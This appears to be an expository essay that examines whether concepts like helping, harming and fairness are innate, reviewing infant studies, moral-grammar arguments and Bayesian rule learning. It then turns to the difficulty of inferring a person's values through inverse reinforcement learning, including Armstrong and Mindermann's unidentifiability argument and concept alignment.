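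During training, the network looks at two successive images and guesses the letter in each. The table turns its guess about the first image into a prediction about the second, and training makes this prediction agree with the network's own guess. For each pair, the researchers calculate

match = d₁e₁/n₁ + d₂e₂/n₂ + … + d₂₆e₂₆/n₂₆

Here dⱼ is the table's probability for letter j for the second image, eⱼ is the network's probability for the same letter and image, and nⱼ is the sum of eⱼ over all the second images. Dividing by nⱼ stops the network from succeeding by labeling every image with the same letter. The network is trained to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log(match) over all the pairs.

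In the language with two letters, suppose the learner sees circle–square, square–circle and square–square. If it takes the circle to be A, the three matches are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the loss is about 0.92. If it takes the circle to be B, the last pair becomes A followed by A, which never happens according to the table. The match is then 0 and the loss is infinite, so the learner can reject this labelling without anyone correcting it.

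| What the designers built in | Spotting "fnord" in handwriting | Spotting "fnord" in photographs | Naming single handwritten letters | Naming single photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of letter pairs | 99.9% | 85% | 82% | 24% |
| Frequencies of single letters (best result) | 69% | 56% | 4% | 5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

A network of the same design trained on labelled images also named 82% of the handwritten letters, so the table was almost as useful as the labels. The method also worked for 2,000 other words and strings, including some that never appeared in the training text.

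This shows that a built-in mechanism can pick out a learned representation without a description of what its instances will look like. The network has 26 outputs, and the table makes the representation of f form at the output reserved for f. Because Pickett and colleagues chose that output in advance, they don't have to search the trained network for the concept. If genes did something similar, Turner's obstacle would not arise for the concepts they targeted this way. Pickett and colleagues suggest that people's wish for social acceptance might be innate in this way, though it might also develop from simpler drives, as when a baby notices that social cues come before food.

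The experiment is much easier than the problem that inspired it. The researchers knew that there were 26 letters and made the table from the same source as the training text. They also gave the detector the word's frequency in the test. Most training runs got stuck on wrong labellings, so the researchers trained 64 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss. The network only detects the word. The researchers propose attaching a reward to the detector, but they did not test whether this would produce a drive.

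Size is another obstacle. A table for 26 letters has 676 entries, but one for 30,000 words would have 900 million, far more than genes could plausibly store. A more compact description of how concepts relate to one another might be enough. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a review, gives some reason to think so. It finds that separately trained systems for language, images and sound arrange their representations in similar ways, even when nobody has matched items across the systems. If most learners arrange concepts in much the same way, designers could describe a concept by its position among the others. But many of these systems learn from material that people produced, so their agreement may partly reflect human concepts.

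Relations can also leave two concepts indistinguishable. The letters l and h are about equally common in English, which is one reason single-letter frequencies were not enough. GOOD and BAD could be confused in the same way if their relations to other concepts mirror each other. For example, people seek and praise what is good, and avoid and blame what is bad. A learner that knew only this pattern might get every relation right and still swap the two concepts. It would need at least one fixed point outside the pattern, such as an innate dislike of pain.

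## Whether infants start with concepts of helping, harming and fairness

People can help by holding a door, lending money or keeping quiet about a surprise party. These acts don't look alike, so HELP fails the perceptual test, and HARM and FAIR fail it for the same reason. A child who started with these concepts would have much less to work out from her parents' approval and scolding. Since 2007, psychologists have tested whether babies distinguish helping from harming before anyone could have taught them to.

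### Babies who watch someone climb a hill

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the best-known experiment in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Babies watched a wooden shape with large eyes, the climber, try twice to get up a steep hill and slide back each time. On the third attempt, either one shape (the helper) pushed it up from below or another (the hinderer) pushed it down from above. Once the babies had lost interest, an experimenter offered them both shapes. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

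To check whether babies simply like things that push upwards, the researchers replaced the climber with a block that had no eyes and never moved by itself. Babies then chose the shape that pushed the block up about as often as the one that pushed it down. So they seemed to care about the pushing only when somebody wanted to reach the top. They could work out that goal if they had the core knowledge of agents that Spelke describes. In a passage that the science journalist Goldman quotes, the researchers point out that the babies were judging strangers who had done nothing to them, as people do in real moral judgments. They suggest that this ability might be "universal and unlearned".

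Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, which happened only after the helper pushed it. They thought babies might like bouncing and dislike collisions. When they made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer pushed it down, most ten-month-olds chose the hinderer. When the climber didn't bounce at all, 7 of 8 babies chose a neutral character, which never touched the climber, over the helper.

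The same idea might explain an earlier result with three-month-olds. When these babies saw the hinderer next to a neutral character, they looked at the hinderer for about 3 seconds and at the neutral character for about 12. They looked about equally at the helper and the neutral character. Hamlin and colleagues concluded that babies start responding to bad behaviour at a younger age than they do to good behaviour. Scarf and colleagues replied that three-month-olds may just enjoy bouncing less than older babies do, but they did not test this.

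In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) answered that Scarf's climber didn't seem to want to get up the hill. Its pupils were loose, so gravity made it look downhill, and it moved up and down at the same fast speed, with no sign of struggling. Pushing someone up a hill is helpful only if they want to go up. Hamlin therefore made new videos that separated the two explanations. In one, the climber looked uphill but never bounced, and 19 of 25 babies chose the helper. In the other, the climber bounced at the top but its pupils were loose, and only 12 of 25 babies chose the helper.

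This is good evidence that babies aren't simply responding to the bouncing. But they might have liked seeing a thing go where its eyes were pointing, which is also a perceptual cue, though a more sophisticated one than bouncing.

### The replications

Other laboratories have had trouble finding the preference. In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) twice failed to replicate a study in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another puppet open a box. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and exactly half of the infants reached for the helper.

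*Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports the largest test, by ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. Kelsey Lucca led the study, and Hamlin co-authored it. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 infants, of whom 567 met the criteria for inclusion. About 49% chose the helper. In the version with a lifeless object, about 56% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%.

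| Study of the hill | Age | What the climber did | Chose the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom | 6 months | Looked uphill, bounced at the top | 12 of 12 |
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom | 10 months | Looked uphill, bounced at the top | 14 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | 10 months | Bounced at the top | 12 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | 10 months | Bounced at the bottom | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | 10 months | Bounced in both places | 8 of 16 |
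| Hamlin | 6 to 11 months | As in the 2007 videos | 20 of 24 |
| Hamlin | 6 to 11 months | As in Scarf's videos | 9 of 24 |
| Hamlin | 6 to 11 months | Looked uphill, never bounced | 19 of 25 |
| Hamlin | 6 to 11 months | Gaze loose, bounced at the top | 12 of 25 |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | 14 to 16 months | New animated version | 16 of 32 |
| ManyBabies | 5½ to 10½ months | New standard version | About 49% |

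Luck alone is unlikely to explain the original result. If babies had no preference, the chance that 26 or more of 28 would pick the helper is about 1 in 660,000. Something about the first experiment probably led babies to choose the helper, but it may not have been the helping. Watching on a screen can't explain the difference, because the babies in Hamlin's 2015 study also watched videos. A preference that depends on unidentified details is poor evidence that babies apply a general concept of helping.

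The preference may be easier to find in other situations. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) used a puppet show in which a bear drops its ball and one rabbit rolls it back while another runs off with it. They tested 24 infants over video calls and measured looking instead of reaching, and 22 looked longer at the helpful rabbit. Woo and colleagues add that meta-analyses still find a preference for helpers overall when they include failed replications. However, meta-analyses can overestimate an effect if failed studies go unpublished, and the ManyBabies researchers had set their methods in advance.

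The show with the ball also matters for the perceptual test, because rolling a ball back doesn't look like pushing someone up a hill. A baby who favoured the helper in both shows would probably be responding to something more abstract than either movement. But different babies usually watch each show, and a different attractive detail in each could explain why they favour the helper.

### Newborns

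Six-month-olds have already had plenty of time to learn that some people are nicer than others. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tested babies about five days old in an Italian hospital. The babies saw two silent cartoons of faceless grey balls side by side, for a minute at a time. In the first experiment, a ball approached a second ball in one cartoon and backed away from it in the other. In the second experiment, a ball tried to climb a slope, and another ball pushed it up in one cartoon and down in the other. Each experiment had a control group, for whom the ball being approached, avoided or pushed never moved by itself.

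| What the newborns saw | Seconds looking at approach or upward push | Seconds looking at retreat or downward push | Looked longer at approach or upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach or retreat | 44.5 | 25.1 | 14 of 18 |
| The same, with a lifeless ball | 30.6 | 30.8 | 8 of 18 |
| Helping or hindering | 45.6 | 30.1 | 14 of 18 |
| The same, with a lifeless ball | 31.6 | 37.5 | 6 of 18 |
| Helping or hindering, with new babies | 45.2 | 28.2 | 14 of 18 |

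Newborns have had almost no chance to learn about helping on slopes. Hamlin adds in *Kindness counts*, a news story from her university, UBC, that they sleep most of the time and can't see clearly at a distance. If the result holds up, some unlearned mechanism probably produces it. But the groups were small, and in the second experiment the babies preferred the helping only during the first of two minutes. The replication had no control with lifeless objects, because Geraci moved to another university and lost access to newborns.

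The babies may also have been using a visible cue. In the helping cartoon, the second ball moves the climber in the direction it was already trying to go, while in the hindering cartoon it moves the climber the opposite way. A baby who liked to see two things move in agreement would look longer at the helping cartoon, and would have no preference when one ball was lifeless, because that ball has no direction of its own. Geraci and colleagues accept that the newborns may have been responding to this kind of alignment. They add that the visual system itself seems to detect social cues, such as whether two bodies face each other.

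A preference for alignment could be innate and still differ from the concept HELP. Someone who grabs a toddler running into traffic moves her away from where she wants to go, but is helping her. The preference might still give an infant a start on learning the concept. It could work like a newly hatched chick's crude detector for its mother, which would mistake a cat for her but is usually right about what is nearby. Geraci and colleagues also cite some evidence that chicks with no visual experience avoid an aggressor more than its victim.

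### What looking and reaching show

When newborns look longer at helping, researchers conclude that they like it, whereas when infants in object experiments look longer at a screen that seems to pass through a block, researchers conclude that they didn't expect it. Either interpretation can be right, but a long look doesn't show whether the baby approves of what it sees, since people also look at things they dislike, such as car crashes.

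Reaching is better evidence of a preference, but a baby can have a motive without the matching value concept. She could feel drawn to the helper without thinking that it is good or did what it ought to do. She might prefer it because it looks like a useful companion for her.

The evidence would be more convincing if infants used the helping or hindering they had seen to draw conclusions about other things, and some experiments suggest that they do. In one, infants saw identical-looking characters appear one at a time, sometimes helping and sometimes hindering, and inferred that two different characters were behind a screen. Other experiments found that infants who had seen one character hinder another no longer expected the hinderer to divide things equally among new characters. This looks like a judgment about what the hinderer is like, because dividing things up doesn't resemble pushing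 or grabbing.

Infants may also be working out who cares about whom. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) suggests that they may treat helping as a sign of a relationship between two individuals rather than of a generally kind character. If so, the infants with the screen could have inferred that one hidden character was the climber's friend and the other its enemy. This explanation fits less well with studies in which infants changed their expectations about how someone would treat strangers, but those infants were at least 14 months old.

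Babies also have trouble with characters who aren't perfectly consistent. Woo and colleagues showed 48 eleven-month-olds one rabbit that always behaved the same way and another that did the opposite four times and then changed its behaviour once. Only 27 looked longer at the rabbit that had been more helpful overall, and the infants didn't seem to notice the change. When the inconsistent act came first, they showed no preference. An adult who saw someone return a ball four times and keep it once would still consider them fairly helpful. The infants may have lost track of who did what, so the results don't show that they lack a concept of helping. But this difficulty does limit what they could learn with that concept from real people, who are rarely consistent.

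### Expecting equal shares

In a 2012 study of fairness, Sloane, Baillargeon and Premack showed 19-month-olds an experimenter with two toys and two giraffe puppets that moved and talked. The infants looked longer when she gave both toys to one giraffe than when she gave one to each. They looked equally at both outcomes when the giraffes were lifeless, and also when the experimenter only lifted covers to reveal toys that were already there. The infants therefore seemed to have an expectation about how people share things, rather than just responding to the symmetry of one toy in front of each giraffe.

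In a second experiment, 21-month-olds expected the experimenter to reward two people when both had done a chore, but not when one had done all the work while the other played. A rule requiring equal numbers would not produce this difference. Geraci and colleagues report that other researchers have found expectations of fair division in infants as young as four months.

Expecting people to share equally is different from thinking that they should. Adults expect commuters to look at their phones, but they don't think commuters have a duty to. A baby whose parents give her and her twin a biscuit each at every snack could learn to expect equal shares without having the concept FAIR. This explanation is harder to believe for four-month-olds, who have seen few things shared out, but nobody has shown that newborns expect equal sharing.

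In 2011, Schmidt and Sommerville tested whether infants' expectations about sharing are linked to their own behaviour. They showed 47 fifteen-month-olds equal and unequal divisions of food, then let each infant choose a favourite from two toys and asked for one of them. Of the infants who gave away their favourite, 92% had looked longer at the unequal division, while 86% of those who gave away the other toy had looked longer at the equal one. So by this age, infants' expectations about sharing seem to be related to their willingness to share. But this could be because generous families teach their children both to share and to expect sharing.

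### The argument from moral judgment

A different argument for innate moral knowledge starts with older children and adults. The legal scholar John Mikhail and the philosopher Susan Dwyer compare morality to language. Linguists such as Noam Chomsky argue that children learn grammatical rules that their parents couldn't state and never teach, so children must start with some knowledge of grammar. Mikhail and Dwyer argue that the same is true of moral rules.

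One of Mikhail's main examples is the difference between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect. Suppose a runaway train is about to kill five people. In an online survey of several thousand people by Marc Hauser, Mikhail and others, about 85% said it was permissible to turn the train onto a side track where it would kill one person, and 12% said it was permissible to push a man in front of the train to stop it. But pushing also involves touching the man, so the survey included two cases that differ in fewer ways. In both, the side track loops back towards the five people. In one version, the train stops because it hits a heavy man, so his death is the means of saving them. In the other, it stops because it hits a heavy object, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. About 56% approved of turning the train in the first version and 72% in the second.

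Most people could not explain why their answers to the first pair of cases differed. Mikhail argues that if adults can't state the principle, they can't have taught it to their children. He concludes that people have an innate moral grammar, which they use to identify an act's causes, aims and side effects and then to apply rules such as a ban on using harm as a means.

Dwyer's example is the difference between moral rules and conventions. Three- and four-year-olds tend to say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher said so. Parents say "don't do that" about both, so Dwyer asks how a child could learn from these commands which rules depend on someone's authority.

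Parents give children some help with this. Judith Smetana found that mothers tend to respond to hitting by talking about how the victim feels, and to breaches of convention by talking about rules and disorder. A child who can notice the difference has evidence about which rules protect people. The evidence about means and side effects is less clear in young children than in adults. When Pellizzoni, Siegal and Surian gave simple versions of the train problem to three- to five-year-olds in 2010, most of the children approved of redirecting the danger but not of pushing someone. They may have objected to the visible physical contact rather than to the use of a person as a means.

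### How a learner could infer a narrow rule

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues argued in 2016 that children could infer such rules from a few examples, using the same reasoning they use to learn words. If someone points to three dalmatians in a row and calls each one a "fep", the word probably means dalmatian, because if it meant dog, at least one of the three would probably have been another breed. Nichols mainly uses this to explain why people distinguish between doing harm and letting it happen, but the same reasoning can also apply to the distinction between harming on purpose and harming as a side effect.

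Suppose the girl who hit her brother, pinched a baby and yanked the cat's tail is considering two rules:

- Narrow rule: don't hurt anyone on purpose, whether as a means or for its own sake.
- Broad rule: don't do anything that ends up hurting anyone, even as a side effect.

Say that the narrow rule covers 10 kinds of act in her daily life. The broad rule covers those 10 and another 10, such as winning a race that her brother badly wanted to win. If her parent's examples are a random sample of what the true rule forbids, each of them has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. After n examples that fit both rules,

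P(narrow | examples) = P(narrow) × (1/10)ⁿ / [P(narrow) × (1/10)ⁿ + P(broad) × (1/20)ⁿ]

Each example therefore doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule.

| Examples, all of hurting on purpose | If she starts at 0.50 for the narrow rule | If she starts at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The child infers, without being told, that the rule doesn't cover side effects, because none of the examples involves one. A single scolding for a side effect would rule out this narrow rule, unless she thought her parent had made a mistake.

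Nichols and colleagues found that people reason in roughly this way. They gave adults examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule. When every offender had brought about the forbidden situation, participants tended to conclude that the rule prohibited only causing it. When some offenders had merely left the situation alone, participants concluded that the rule prohibited that too. Records of parents talking to young children also suggest that parents nearly always correct children for what they did rather than for what they let happen. The experiments show that people can learn this way, but they don't show that toddlers do, because the participants were adults who already knew many rules.

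The calculation depends on how the parent chooses examples. If the parent only reacts to what the girl does, and she has only ever hurt people on purpose, both rules predict the three scoldings equally well, so she can't tell which is right. She would have to learn from the times when her parent didn't object. Suppose that, under the broad rule, her parent would object to a harmful side effect 80% of the time. The probability that three such side effects would all pass without comment is then 0.2³, or 0.008, so her parent's silence all three times would be strong evidence for the narrow rule. Mikhail and Dwyer mainly consider what parents teach, but children can also learn from the harms their parents don't object to.

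A preference for narrow rules can also lead a learner to a rule that is too narrow. The rule "don't hit brothers, pinch babies or yank cats' tails" covers only 3 kinds of act, so it gives the girl's three examples a probability of (1/3)³, about 37 times as high as under the narrow rule. She would adopt it unless she had started out thinking it less than 1/37 as likely as the narrow rule, so she needs an inductive bias towards rules that apply to people in general. She could have learned part of this bias as an overhypothesis if the earlier rules she learned applied to everyone. Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols gave a similar explanation in 2017 for why people expect a new rule to be about what people do, not what they allow.

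### What both accounts take for granted

Nichols's learner has to be able to state the narrow rule before she can find evidence for it. To state it, she needs concepts of an agent, of harm, and of intention, which lets her separate what someone aimed at from what merely resulted. Without a concept of intention, she could not consider the narrow rule and would have to adopt the broad one.

Mikhail's moral grammar needs the same concepts, because it can't forbid harm as a means until the mind has worked out who intended what and who got hurt. The two accounts differ on whether children learn the rule, but neither explains how children get the concepts it uses. Nichols can allow that children learned these concepts earlier in some other way. The best evidence that infants start with any of these concepts is about agents and goals. The evidence about harm is much weaker, since it comes mostly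 from the experiments with helpers and hinderers. A child might instead build a concept of harm from her own pain and the distress she sees in others, especially if she has innate social drives that make their distress unpleasant to her.

A child also needs the concept FORBIDDEN, or something close to it. Without it, she could learn to predict every scolding and still not understand that some acts are wrong even when nobody objects.

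## What feedback leaves undetermined about a person's values

A child who learns from scolding has to work out what her parents care about from what they say and do. Engineers who want an AI system to learn people's values can give it much the same task, called inverse reinforcement learning. In this reversal of ordinary reinforcement learning, the system sees how someone acts and has to infer what reward that person is pursuing.

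Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. It appeals to engineers because people can often show what they want more easily than they can write it as a formula. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. It is unclear what reward would teach the robot to do this well, but plenty of people can demonstrate it. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

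An inferred reward can be more useful than a copy of someone's behaviour. In one experiment, researchers used demonstrations to teach simulated four-legged "ants" to walk, then disabled two of their legs. An ant trained to imitate the demonstrations failed completely, but one that had inferred a reward learned to crawl.

### How an observer infers a reward

An observer needs some assumption about how rewards lead to choices. A common one is that people usually choose the best option but sometimes slip, and slip less often when more is at stake:

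P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / [the sum of exp(Q(b)/σ) over all the available actions b]

Q(a) is the total reward the person expects after choosing a, including later rewards, and σ measures how often they make mistakes. Suppose σ is 1 and a woman chooses coffee over tea 88% of the time. Then Q(coffee) − Q(tea) = ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. Her choices determine only this difference, so the two drinks could be worth 2 and 0 to her or 102 and 100. This ambiguity is harmless because both pairs of values rank the drinks the same way.

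Other ambiguities matter more. Suppose the same woman walks along a canal to a bakery every morning. She might get a reward of 10 for reaching the bakery and none for the canal. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value to her by 0.9, stepping onto the canal path is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Or she might get a reward of 9 for stepping onto the path and none for the bakery. An observer would see the same walk in both cases. But if the council opened a shorter road to the bakery, she would take it only if she wanted the bread.

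Rawat and Rust give the general rule. An observer can choose any function h that assigns a number to each situation and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × [the expected value of h(s′)] − h(s)

without changing what the person does. In the example, h is 10 on the canal path and 0 everywhere else.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer can remove this second kind of ambiguity by watching the person in well-chosen environments, such as a town with the new road. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between them. But both results require the observer to be right about how the person turns rewards into choices.

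### One biscuit and three explanations

Suppose a girl gives the last biscuit to her friend Maya. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer who assumes nothing about the girl's rationality cannot infer her preferences from this choice or from anything else she does.

They describe a person as a pair. The reward R scores every action in every situation. The planner p turns a reward into behaviour, and it contains all the person's good sense, mistakes and biases. A pair explains someone's behaviour π if p(R) = π. At least three pairs explain what happened to the biscuit:

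| The girl | Reward for giving | Reward for keeping | How she chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is rational and wants Maya to have it | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Gives it away |
| Wants to keep it but pursues the opposite of her goal | 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Gives it away |
| Has no goal | 0 | 0 | Gives biscuits away whatever the rewards are | Gives it away |

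These explanations make the same prediction but call for different kinds of help. An assistant that believed the girl was rational would offer the next biscuit to Maya. If it believed she pursued the opposite of her goal, it would save the biscuit for the girl. If it believed she had no goal, it would have no reason to do either.

An observer can describe everything a person might ever do as perfectly rational by scoring each action she would take as 1 and every other action as 0. The observer can also describe the same behavior as perfectly perverse by reversing the signs of the scores and assuming that she always chooses the lowest-scoring action. More observation does not show which description is correct, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation.

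Asking a person what she values doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. The same is true of the ratings that companies use to train AI systems. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that learn from an expert's comparisons between pairs of behaviours. These methods have to assume that people tend to favour the behaviour they value more.

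For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. An assistant that allows for every reward therefore cannot rule out serious mistakes. Everitt and colleagues proved, in a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann use, that whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward is at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose it must give the biscuit to one of the two girls, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. The worst possible loss is 2. If the assistant tosses a coin, its expected loss is 1 whichever choice is right.

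### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that "She likes Maya" only sounds simpler than "she wants the biscuit and always does the opposite of what she wants". They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

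Suppose the shortest program that predicts everything the girl would do is 1,000,000 bits long. Adding a short program that runs the planner on the reward turns any pair that explains her behaviour into a program that predicts it, so no pair can be much shorter than 1,000,000 bits. The pair with no goal is hardly any longer than that, because it consists of the program for her behaviour plus a reward of 0. The perfectly rational and perfectly perverse pairs also need only a few extra lines. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

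Simplicity also does not distinguish the true pair from its opposite. If the girl's real planner is p and her real reward is R, an observer can put a minus sign in front of both. The minus signs cancel, so the new pair predicts the same behaviour, and its description is almost exactly as long.

A few extra bits can still matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each one halves an explanation's probability. Ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. However, which explanation is longer depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single character. Only someone who already knew the correct pair could choose the language for that reason.

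They also conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the three odd ones, because it would have to specify every human bias exactly. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair would also have to include answers to questions on which people disagree, such as which choices count as mistakes. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

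This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Human biases may be complicated, but they affect behaviour, so a program that predicts the behaviour has to include them. The shortest way to predict the girl's behaviour might be to simulate her actual desires and way of pursuing them. The true pair would then be about as simple as the odd ones, but it would still be tied with its opposite, so Occam's razor would not identify it.

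Other ways of measuring simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the planner-reward pair with no goal, which runs as fast as a program that directly produces the same behaviour. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out all three odd pairs, but someone could construct other odd pairs whose complexity is evenly divided.

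An assistant that mistakes the girl's reward for its opposite will predict her behavior perfectly, but it will work against her when it tries to help. This kind of ambiguity can be harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* discusses two theories of gravity that make exactly the same predictions, so it makes no practical difference which one people use.

### The assumptions an observer needs

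Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, an observer might assume that people usually get closer to what they want, and that a sigh after a decision is a sign of regret. They compare the need for such assumptions to Hume's argument that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is.

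People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation. Mikhail and Dwyer make a similar argument about moral rules.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument holds for a learner that knows only what other people do. But children also know how things feel to them. A girl who likes biscuits and dislikes falling over can guess that Maya does too, and so reject the explanation that Maya falls over because she enjoys it. She still has to assume that other people are like her, but this is a much smaller assumption than assuming a complete theory of human rationality. In Byrnes's account, her brain does something like this when it infers other people's feelings from what she has felt herself.

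An observer could also examine how the person's brain makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who decides to stay in a hand against a man she may be attracted to. She might want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in when the chance is high, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from the man's confident behaviour and stays in when the chance is low, she wants to lose. Both procedures can lead to the same choice, but an observer who could read them could tell which goal she has. To do so, the observer would need a way to identify her concepts, including which part of her brain represents winning.

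### What later work can identify

Researchers have since made progress by stating their assumptions and working out what follows. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) states that a person's reward and planner together contain more information than their behaviour does. It assumes that an observer who knows both the planner and the behaviour can work out the reward. In the biscuit example, an observer who knows that the girl takes the action with the highest reward can conclude that she prefers giving.

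Nobody will ever have a perfect model of the human planner, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how wrong a model can be before it leads to the wrong reward. They derive exact conditions for three standard models, including one in which people always choose the best option and one in which they make mistakes according to the formula for coffee and tea. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model can cause large errors about the reward, but these errors shrink as the model improves. This finding is more encouraging than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because it suggests that a rough understanding of human mistakes is useful.

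Designers can build particular mistakes into their model of how a person chooses. For example, many people resolve to skip dessert and then eat it when it arrives. An observer who assumes that they discount future rewards at a steady rate may treat the resolution as a mistake, but a model that gives extra weight to immediate rewards, like the one Evans and colleagues built in 2016, can explain both the resolution and the lapse. Shah and colleagues instead tried to learn from data how people choose, but ran into serious practical difficulties. People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that most methods treat a person's way of choosing as fixed, and it studies how to infer rewards without assuming that learners are nearly optimal.

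Economists have faced a version of this problem for decades, and they often solve it by finding something they can safely assume. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers are rewarded for winning the game, and used this to infer what the players believed about their serves. Another study, of people who read serial fiction, assumed that stopping brings a reward of zero and measured all other rewards against that. If such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions when circumstances change. But some predictions are safe even when several rewards fit the data, because all of those rewards lead to the same prediction.

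Even a correct ranking of someone's options may not show why they prefer some to others. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning recovers people's preferences but not the rewards that originally produced them. A man may go running because he enjoys it or because he thinks it is good for his heart. If his doctor tells him that running is harming his heart, an assistant needs to know which reason he had to tell whether he still has a reason to run.

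### When the person represents the situation differently

So far the observer and the person have agreed on what the options are. In transport research, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that a model that omits part of a traveller's situation may treat the traveller's beliefs or constraints as preferences. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about concepts. If a man stands in a bike lane without knowing what one is, an observer who assumes he knows may conclude that he wants to be hit by a bicycle.

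Their model has the observer infer two things at once: the person's reward R, and the person's construal T̃, which is a simplified picture of what each action leads to. Given a path ζ that the person took,

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

A standard observer assumes that the person's picture matches the real world and infers only R.

In their main example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast food restaurant. Sometimes the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. Suppose that an observer initially thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer either place and equally likely to know or not know about unlocked buildings. Suppose also that she goes to her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and to the restaurant whenever she thinks she can't reach the bakery. The observer watches three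 trips:

| Trip | Where Alice goes | Probability that she prefers the bakery, if the observer assumes she knows about unlocked buildings | The same probability, if the observer also considers that she may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both places on an open street | Bakery | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Bakery in the courtyard | Restaurant | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Bakery in the courtyard | Restaurant | 0.05 | 0.91 |

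The standard observer becomes confident in the wrong answer, and more trips to the courtyard would increase its confidence. The other observer explains all three trips by supposing that Alice likes the bakery and doesn't know about the shortcut.

Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations on three grids, where coloured squares stood for the two places and pale "notches" in dark blocks stood for unlocked buildings. They also give an upper limit on how much worse an assistant could do by ignoring construals:

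gap ≤ [γ / (1 − γ)²] × [largest reward] × [mismatch between the real world and the person's picture]

The fraction is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the error can be much larger for someone who plans far ahead. This is a limit on the error, not an estimate of its usual size.

They then showed 100 people the same paths and asked whether each walker preferred the pink or the yellow goal and whether the walker knew about the notches. When the walker knew about the notches, 98% or 99% of participants identified the preferred goal. In the difficult case, where the walker preferred the pink goal but could usually see no way to reach it, 70% did. Participants' answers about goals correlated at 0.970 with the model that considered construals and at 0.757 with the standard model.

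These correlations are weak evidence, since each is based on only four scenarios. The instructions also told participants that walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. So the study shows that people can reason about how someone else understands a situation when prompted, but not that they do it spontaneously. Also, a walker who overlooks a notch lacks information rather than a concept.

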